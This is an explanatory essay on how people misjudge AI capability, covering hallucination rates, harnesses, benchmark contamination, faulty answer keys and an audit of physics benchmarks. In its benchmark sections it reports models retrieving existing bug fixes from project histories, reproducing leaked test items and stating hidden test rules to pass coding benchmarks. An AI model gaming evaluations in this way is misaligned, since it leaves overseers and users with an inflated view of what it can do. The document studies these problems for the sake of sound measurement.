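# Overestimating and Underestimating What Current AI Systems Know and Can Work Out

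## What is being judged, and the two ways to misjudge it

A large language model (from here on, a model) is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People use models to look things up, check arguments, write software and do research, so they have to judge how much a model knows and how well it reasons. They overestimate a model when they think it knows more or reasons better than it does, and underestimate it when they think it knows less or reasons worse. People make both errors, sometimes about the same model in the same month.

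GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, can be misjudged in both ways. On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds the shortest set of links connecting all the points of a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. Researchers had spent decades looking for a method this fast that used no random steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that the main ideas came entirely from the model, and that their own work was to verify and simplify them. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for the same model, where a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. When Astra did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer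 more often than it declined to answer.

Both results are real, but a person who knows only one of them could conclude too much from it. Someone who has heard only about the algorithm might trust the model on a date or a dosage, while someone who has seen only the invented facts might dismiss its mathematics without reading it.

### Models, reasoning budgets, tools and harnesses

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It takes a question as text and produces an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. Any text it writes before reaching the answer therefore serves as working space, like scratch paper for a person doing long division.

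The reasoning budget is the amount of text or computation a model may use before it answers. Users usually see it as an "effort" setting, and it greatly affects performance. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that when frontier models (the most capable available at a given date) had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they succeeded half the time on problems that take a person just over three minutes. That problem length has been doubling roughly every year, but it is still tiny compared with the length the same kind of model can handle when it can write out its reasoning.

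A tool is anything outside the network that the model can call, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The harness is the software around the model that lets it use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and calls the model again, in a loop that needs no human between steps.

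The same model can score very differently depending on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 99.9% with a proprietary harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one.

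Readers may fairly ask which of those figures belongs to "the AI". van Duijn and colleagues compare this to the old question of whether a notebook that someone reliably consults counts as part of their memory. They note that an ability missing from a bare model can appear once a harness is added, and that different studies judge different things. The question needs no general answer as long as anyone who reports a result also reports the configuration, meaning the model version, effort setting, tools, prompt, harness and budget.

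### The five parts of epistemic capability

Epistemic capability is the ability to know things, reason from them, weigh evidence, recognise one's own ignorance and discover things nobody knew before. A system can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

Stored knowledge is what a model can state without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests it with difficult factual questions from business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, answered 68% of them correctly.

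The same questions also test whether a model recognises what it doesn't know, because it may decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and withheld answers. If a model with a rate of 59% got 60 questions in 100 right, it would give about 24 wrong answers, not 59, and would decline or partly answer the other 16.

The benchmark's net score shows most clearly how far the two abilities can differ, because it rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Fable gets 68 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong, while Carbon gets about 59 right and four or five wrong. Fable gets more questions right, but about one in four of the answers it gives is wrong,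 compared with roughly one in fourteen for Carbon. A user who cannot check the answers may care more about that error rate than about the number of right answers.

Inference is working out what follows from the information one has. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which the model must calculate California Medicaid's spending on medical transport from the programme's expenditure reports. To do this, it must choose the right figures and combine them correctly.

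A model that can find a source may still judge it badly, because weighing evidence is a separate skill. Before the US midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability (*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026). ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site made to look like a local newspaper. All 16 of the site's stories were about McCann. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) received false claims from several models both before and after it had published articles about those claims.

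Finally, discovery is finding out something no one knew, as with the network algorithm. It draws on the other four abilities but does not guarantee them. A system that is often wrong can still discover things if someone or something catches its errors, as when a mathematician checks proposed proofs and throws away the failures.

A single verdict on "AI" has to average over all this. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the strengths of six systems and found that their profiles were similar. All six were strong in factual memory, language and social cognition, and the differences between capabilities were substantially larger than the differences between systems. For many purposes, then, it is more useful to ask which capability a task needs than which model to use. Recognising what they don't know looks like an exception, since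 hallucination rates range from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model that is strong in one area can be very weak in another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual puzzles, including counting tangled loops and counting the regions of a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, a leader at reasoning and coding at the time, solved three puzzles. Newer models have since replaced both, but anyone who had judged their visual ability by their coding would have badly overestimated it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Averaging the two into a single grade would misrepresent both.

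### Performance and competence

Every figure so far records what a system did on some occasion, which may differ from what it is able to do. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky called these performance and competence. Competence is usually defined as the knowledge inside a person that underlies an ability, and performance as the behaviour that others can observe. One objection to applying these definitions to a machine is that they seem to assume it has knowledge in the human sense.

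Millière and Rathkopf (2026) avoid the assumption in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define performance as "how closely a system's behavior aligns with some normative standard of success" on a task, and competence as the system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions". A normative standard is whatever separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither definition requires a mind, so both apply even to a pocket calculator, which has competence at division but no performance when its battery is flat.

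Their two human examples are a student who cheats and a student who panics. Put beside the ordinary cases, they fill a table.

| | The competence is there | The competence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The test goes well | A student who has learned the material answers correctly. A model applies a general method of addition. | A student cheats. A model repeats memorised sums and cannot do new ones. |
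| The test goes badly | A student who knows the material panics. A model has to answer at once, and would have succeeded with room to reason. | A student never learned the material. A model fails however good the conditions are. |

A test score shows whether a system passed, but not whether it has the knowledge or reasoning ability being tested. People overestimate a system when it passes without that ability and they assume it has it, and underestimate a system when it fails despite having the ability and they assume it doesn't.

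Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers guard against these mistakes unequally. Psychologists use the distinction both to doubt human subjects' successes and to excuse their failures, but Millière and Rathkopf observe that people use it almost only to doubt successes when the subject is a language model. They suspect a respectable motive, the wish not to see a human mind where there is none, but correcting for one bias by adopting the opposite one does not make the assessment fair.

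"Ideal conditions" is vague enough that an enthusiast could excuse any failure by saying that conditions were not ideal enough. So the claim that a model has a hidden competence needs its own evidence. Researchers have to either identify the obstacle, remove it and see whether the failures stop, or look inside the network for the mechanism. The model must also still do the task itself under the improved conditions, because a correct response to a prompt that contains the answer shows only that the model can copy.

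### Best case, reliability and typical use

People who ask how good a system is may want to know what it can do at its best, how consistently it does so, or what an ordinary user gets. An honest answer to one of these questions can badly mislead someone who meant another.

Most of the famous best cases come from mathematics. The Week's *Proof* reports that a swarm of 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* adds that the company spent millions of dollars on computing in its attempt on such problems. The result shows that AI can solve a problem like this, but it is little evidence of how well AI will answer a question typed into a phone.

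Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts at the same task. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in the data-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. If a model had the same 91% chance of success on every question and every attempt, its average accuracy over five attempts (mean@5) would be 91%. The share of questions it solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) would be above 99.99%, and the share it solved all five times would be about 62%. All three numbers describe the same system, and a company can choose which one to put in a press release. Real questions differ in difficulty, so OpenAI's figure by itself implies only that average accuracy on a single attempt was between 62.5% and 91%.

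Typical use depends first on which model people use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol, which costs developers a quarter as much, for everyday work. If customers follow this advice, most questions go to a model that isn't the company's best. Typical use also depends on the chatbot's search function, its safeguards and how people phrase their questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude did worst. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that a comparison with the ordinary web version had given similar results. Both sides were right to focus on whether the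 tested configuration was the one voters use.

### Where capabilities stand in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's composite index, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 close behind. In mathematics, the best systems have exceeded what most people expected this decade. Aaronson reports that Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, with formal proofs that a computer can check.

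Factual reliability has also improved quickly. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score is now 54, although the firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

Current AI systems do worse at ordinary professional work than at mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

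## Flaws in test questions and marking

A model can score well without the ability being tested if the questions have leaked or the marking is too generous. If the answer key is wrong, a model that has the ability will lose marks for correct answers. Both problems weaken what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because the ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

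### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the public web, where most benchmarks are also available, so test questions and answers easily end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark soon spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Even careful developers therefore struggle to keep them out.

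A simple formula shows how much this can raise a score. Let c be the share of a benchmark's questions that the model saw in training, m its accuracy on those questions, and p its accuracy on questions it has never seen. Then:

score = c·m + (1 − c)·p

Suppose 30% of the test questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 50% of new ones. The developer would report a score of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5%, but a user with new questions should expect 50%.

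The overestimate is c(m − p), or 13.5 points here. A stronger model that gets 90% of new questions right would gain only 1.5 points from the same leak. So if the same questions have leaked into every model's training data, contamination raises weak models' scores most and makes the gaps between models look smaller than they are. This fits the research that *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) summarises, in which the same overlap affects models differently and inflated scores don't always change the ranking.

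Outsiders rarely know c, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to look for leaks. The researchers tested four public base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to reproduce other questions from the same test word for word, along with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and in one case it copied a typing error. DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

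The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. This correction is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, its score fell from 91% to 17%. But about 80% of the questions had leaked, so ERNIE got about 86% of the rest right. It may have been trained on some of those too, since a model can't always recite the questions it was trained on. Its real accuracy on new problems of this kind could therefore be almost anywhere between 17% and 86%.

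Contamination can also involve the hidden tests used to mark a model's work. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. The instructions don't specify vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check them. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. It stated such hidden rules while solving 14% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor. These rates are approximate because an automatic judge counted the cases.

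Another way to detect the problem is to change familiar questions slightly and see whether scores drop. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, such as requiring lowercase file names, and adjusts the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops don't prove that the models had memorised the tasks. Some changes may have made the tasks harder, and a developer can train a model on similar tasks without using the real ones. Whatever the cause, a user whose tasks differ slightly from the benchmark's should not expect a model to succeed as often as its original score suggests.

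DeepSWE was itself an attempt to start over with new tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, and zero on DeepSWE. The new tasks were also harder, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 39% came from memory.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a test that depends less on question difficulty, in which the model has to supply a hidden answer option from a multiple-choice question. Someone who knows the subject can find the right answer, but usually can't guess the exact wording of a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the missing option much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because the options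 followed a pattern.

### Shortcuts and generous marking

A model can also pass a test by taking a shortcut that doesn't require the ability being tested. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution may be on the web or in the project's own history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. Its scores dropped sharply when the testers closed off the project history and restricted internet access. Jain published this for Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and so has a commercial interest in how models rank. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the same benchmark after finding that models copied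 solutions from project histories.

Looking up a known fix is sensible for a programmer. It leads to an overestimate only when readers take the score as evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

Marking that checks too little has a similar effect. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from open-source projects, a model's code counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stricter tests for about half of the problems. These rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions. The five best systems lost 14.6 points on average, and the one that had been first fell to fifth.

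Code that passes every test may still not be good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared automatic marking with the judgement of people who maintain software projects, and found that many passing solutions would not have been accepted. METR concludes that a naive reading of the scores may lead people to overestimate how useful the systems are without human feedback or more careful prompting.

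### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark with no leaks and perfect marking can still mislead if its questions don't represent the ability it is named after. To study how often this might happen, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, recording how each defined the ability it was meant to measure, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. The selection started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which a search of titles and abstracts narrowed to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers examined the rest by hand.

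Almost every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% took some of them from such datasets. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many published differences between models could be due to chance. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

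These weaknesses can make a score too high or too low. The problems in AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score may therefore overestimate how well it will do with awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, so a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong will score too low.

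Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define the ability they want to measure
- keep other abilities from affecting the result
- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task
- explain the limits of any reused data
- check for contamination and keep some questions private
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

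They apply the list to GSM8K and find the benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably helped to raise scores over time. They are more doubtful about using it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed moderately well (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

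Average scores can also hide large differences between topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where a model scored 54% on a mathematics benchmark overall, but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. The paper also found that a typical set of ten benchmarks left out some concepts completely, including some legal ones, so a model could be very bad at those without its scores being any lower.

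Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate than any one of them, as it does in psychology. Independent errors tend to cancel out when scores are combined, but errors from contamination do less so, because leaked questions raise scores on every benchmark they affect.

### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a solver who gets every question right will score only about 90%, because its answers to those questions won't match the key.

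Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 20% of the questions loses about two points, while a perfect model loses ten. As models improve, wrong keys account for a growing share of their apparent failures. A score well above 1 − e, where e is the fraction of keys that are wrong, is also suspicious because the model may have seen the answer key.

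OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bugs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

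The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for, but the model recalled in its reasoning that the setting was added in a later version of the software. OpenAI probed three models for leaks, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The benchmark's scores were therefore too low for models that had not seen the answers and too high for those that had, and nobody could tell from the score alone which was happening.

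OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. A separate audit of every task, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable as written. Yet the best models had reached 80.3%, when the highest possible score would be 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that are too easy to pass. Copied fixes probably explain some of the rest.

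Fixing flawed tasks can change scores a lot. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates on Terminal-Bench before and after its maintainers fixed a group of tasks. On one programming task, the average pass rate across all the systems tested rose from 5% to 80%. Two tasks that no system had solved became solvable. The pass rate on another task fell from 53% to 37% because the old version had given credit for wrong outputs.

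### The Yale audit of six physics benchmarks

Physicists who used frontier models in their work often found them much better than the published benchmark scores implied. To find out why, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Yale University, audited six physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw largely on existing exercises and exams. The other three contain original questions by experts: CMT-Benchmark on condensed matter, CritPt on research-level physics, and HLE-Physics, the physics part of the general test Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered text-only questions with a definite final answer.

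The team first scored three models in the usual way. They were GPT-5.6-Sol (an earlier OpenAI model), Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists then reviewed questions in their own fields and placed each apparent failure in one of three categories:

- **Model error:** the question and the key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and the key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the marking program rejects it.
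- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the key is wrong.

One grader error occurred on a PHYBench problem in which three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them and a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), while the key gives √6·P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer. But the marking program compares how expressions are written, and it gave the model zero.

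Some of the benchmark errors are just as plain. The answer to one HLE-Physics question is the ratio of two quantities, each equal to one minus a cosine. A cosine is never greater than one, so the ratio can't be negative, but the answer key gives −√2. The reviewer found an arithmetic mistake in the key and agreed with the model's answer, 2 − √2.

On four of the benchmarks, reviewers examined 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. They attributed 143 of the failures to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 12 to the model. The team then removed the faulty questions from these benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, it repaired faulty questions where it could, for example by adding a missing assumption. It then tested the models again and marked their answers on all six benchmarks with the same AI-based method.

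Scores rose on every benchmark. All the scores in the table are for GPT-5.6-Sol and average four attempts per question, except the first CritPt score, which averages five. The fourth column, calculated from the team's figures, shows the highest score the model could have reached if the team had dropped questions but left the marking and the remaining questions unchanged.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Highest score from dropping questions alone | Score after |
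|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 18% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 62% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 42% | 87.5% |

### How far the audit can be trusted

The fourth column matters because of how the team chose questions to review. On PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. Removing questions that a model fails will raise its score even if the questions are sound. The scores before and after the review also come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure only the benchmark's faults.

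HLE-Physics is the clearest case. Before the audit, the model earned the equivalent of 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If all of that credit came from the 116 questions that remained, removing the other 86 would alone have raised the score to 82%, above the measured 78.7%. The whole rise therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right that those 86 questions were faulty.

The team also didn't check the 104 questions that the model had passed in the selection run. Some of those may be faulty too, and a full audit would have removed them. If half of them were faulty, the model would have solved 56 of the remaining 64 questions (88%), counting the four that the marker had wrongly rejected. That figure allows up to five attempts per question, so it isn't comparable with the 78.7%, but it suggests that the model's strong result doesn't come from checking only the failures.

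Other models also improved on HLE-Physics. Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%, and Kimi K3 from 47.0% to 72.8%. The team had not used these models' failures to choose the questions, so the rises rule out that it had simply removed questions that only GPT-5.6-Sol found hard. However, they don't show that the questions were faulty. Every model would fail a question with a wrong answer key, but they might also all fail a sound question that is very difficult, and only the reviewers' judgment of the physics can distinguish the two cases.

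The reviewers were physics PhD students who could see an AI-generated first assessment, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same category 71% of the time. A third reviewer settled the rest. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, they differed only on whether the question or the marking was at fault, and in either case the model was not. Even if all 22 of the other disagreements had been settled as model errors, the model would have been responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures.

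Scores on the other benchmarks depend less on which questions are kept. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions could have raised the score by only four or five points, so nearly all of the improvement came from better marking. The same is true of other models. Fable 5, for example, rose from 7.5% to 84.8% on PRISM-Physics. The new AI marker could be too generous, but that can't explain examples like the rope, where anyone can check that the two answers are equal.

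CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. Reviewers checked all 50 questions regardless of how the model had done, repaired 29, dropped one, and used the same marking method before and after the repairs. Scores rose from 61.0% to 87.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 53.5% to 85.2% for Fable 5 and from 50.5% to 78.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A repair could make a question easier by spelling out something a good physicist would have assumed, although Ansari and colleagues say their repairs did not simplify the physics.

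On CritPt, reviewers checked 56 of the 70 questions, again regardless of the model's answers. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone had repaired a question. Leaving out the other 14 could not have raised the score much above 40%, so most of the gap must come from the marking or the answer key. The official answers are not public, so the reviewers had to work out their own. Each question had a single reviewer, who could use AI tools, so some of the new answers could share the model's mistakes. But Anthropic's separate set of expert corrections led to a similar result, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 88.4% on the corrected version.

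There is strong evidence that the original scores underestimated these models. The size of the error is well established for PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and CMT-Benchmark, but less certain for HLE-Physics. Not every model scored high after the corrections, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached only 38.8% on HLE-Physics.

Removing the false failures also makes the real ones easier to see. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and GPT-5.6-Sol applied a centre-of-mass rule to the fragments' landing points. The rule applies only to positions at the same moment, and the fragments could land at different times. The model made this mistake in all four attempts. In another problem, it found all the numbers it needed but added their reciprocals, when the correct answer was the sum of the numbers themselves.

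### Unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new benchmark instead of repairing old ones. Its 50 unpublished problems come from experts in many areas of theoretical physics, and an expert in the right area could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Most problems adapt a calculation from a recent paper so that the answer changes and can't be guessed from the old one. Nearly all the answers are numbers, which avoids the marking problem with the rope.

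GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's Codex harness and with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right.

As in the Yale audit, the answers marked wrong seem to have been checked most closely. This is less of a worry here, because an answer marked right had to match an expert's number that was very hard to guess. A wrong answer would usually pass only if the model and the expert had made the same mistake. Contamination is harder to rule out, because some of the experts had used AI tools while preparing their solutions. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the published literature. That is real knowledge,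 and is different from having memorised the answers to these problems.

A single run on 50 problems leaves some uncertainty about the model's true success rate. A model with a true rate of 90% would get 49 or more right in about one run in 30. The result also covers only final answers, whereas people assess whole proofs in First Proof, a similar mathematics challenge.

Marking the full argument can give a lower score than marking only the final answer. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to derive published results in theoretical physics and marked each part of the derivation. GPT-5.6-Sol got 88% of the parts right, but only 68% of the problems completely right. Most of its errors were missing or unsupported steps, and someone marking only the final answer could have overlooked many of them.

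### Questions chosen because models fail them

Chandra and colleagues kept problems in their test even if AI could solve them, because they wanted it to represent the calculations physicists actually do. Many benchmark makers instead try questions out on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), when Humanity's Last Exam was released, it consisted of questions that every model tested had failed.

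This is a sensible way to make a hard test, but the resulting scores are very little help in judging a model's overall ability. As Bowman (2021) explains in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, if a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. A model that gets 99% of all physics questions right would score zero on a test made from the other 1%. The same method could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero, since people sometimes disagree with the official answer even when they have read the question properly.

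Readers who don't know how the questions were chosen can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Bowman found a paper that cited results from such a test as evidence that language models ignore negation, but didn't mention that the test's makers had chosen questions to defeat a model.

Comparisons with newer models can also mislead when a test is built from one model's failures. A second model that is no better than the first but makes different mistakes will score well above zero, which will look like a big improvement. A model that makes similar mistakes will do badly, however able it is in general.

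Building a test from questions a model failed also raises the share of faulty questions, because a model will usually be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. The share grows as the model improves. Suppose that 5% of the candidate questions have wrong keys and that a model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails nearly all of the faulty questions and 20% of the sound ones, so about 21% of the questions it fails are faulty. If it solves 95% of the sound questions, the share rises to about 51%.

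In HLE-Physics, reviewers judged at least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) faulty. The models that first screened the questions were much weaker than today's, so this effect probably explains only part of that number. The Yale team found that 95% of the failures it reviewed on four benchmarks were not the model's fault. That model was very strong, and by the same arithmetic, a weaker one would be at fault for a larger share of its failures.

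## How the conditions of a test change the result

A model may fail because of how the tester set up the test, even when the question is sound and the marking fair. Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that failure on a test always shows that the model lacks the ability. An auxiliary factor is anything that affects the result without being part of the ability under test. For example, a student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper, though she knows no more mathematics than before.

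Millière and Rathkopf find three causes of such failures in language models: extra demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the network. Testers try to remove these obstacles through elicitation, which means using prompts, examples, tools or more computation to get a model to show what it can do. They will underestimate the model if they do too little of this, and overestimate it if they supply part of the answer.

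### Extra demands in the task

Grammar is unusually well suited to measuring the effect of extra demands. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can calculate the probability of a whole sentence. If "Every child has studied" is more probable than "Every child have studied", the model has picked up the rule. The researcher could instead number the two sentences, show them to the model and ask for the number of the better one. The model must then also interpret the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to a number.

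Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models both by prompting them and by reading the probabilities they assign to text. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answers to questions about grammar don't prove that it lacks the grammar.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, then asked whether extra demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt young children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking with reading probabilities. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given answers. For the tasks marked right or wrong,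 they measured the "demand gap" in log odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the accuracy with the less demanding method and p₂ the accuracy with the more demanding one. A model that scored 90% and 75% would have a gap of ln 9 − ln 3, or about 1.1.

The gap between scores on the less demanding and more demanding versions of a test was smaller for larger models, and this trend was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. The gap also shrank over the training of a single model, OLMo 7B. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one, and can make an ability seem to appear later in training than it does.

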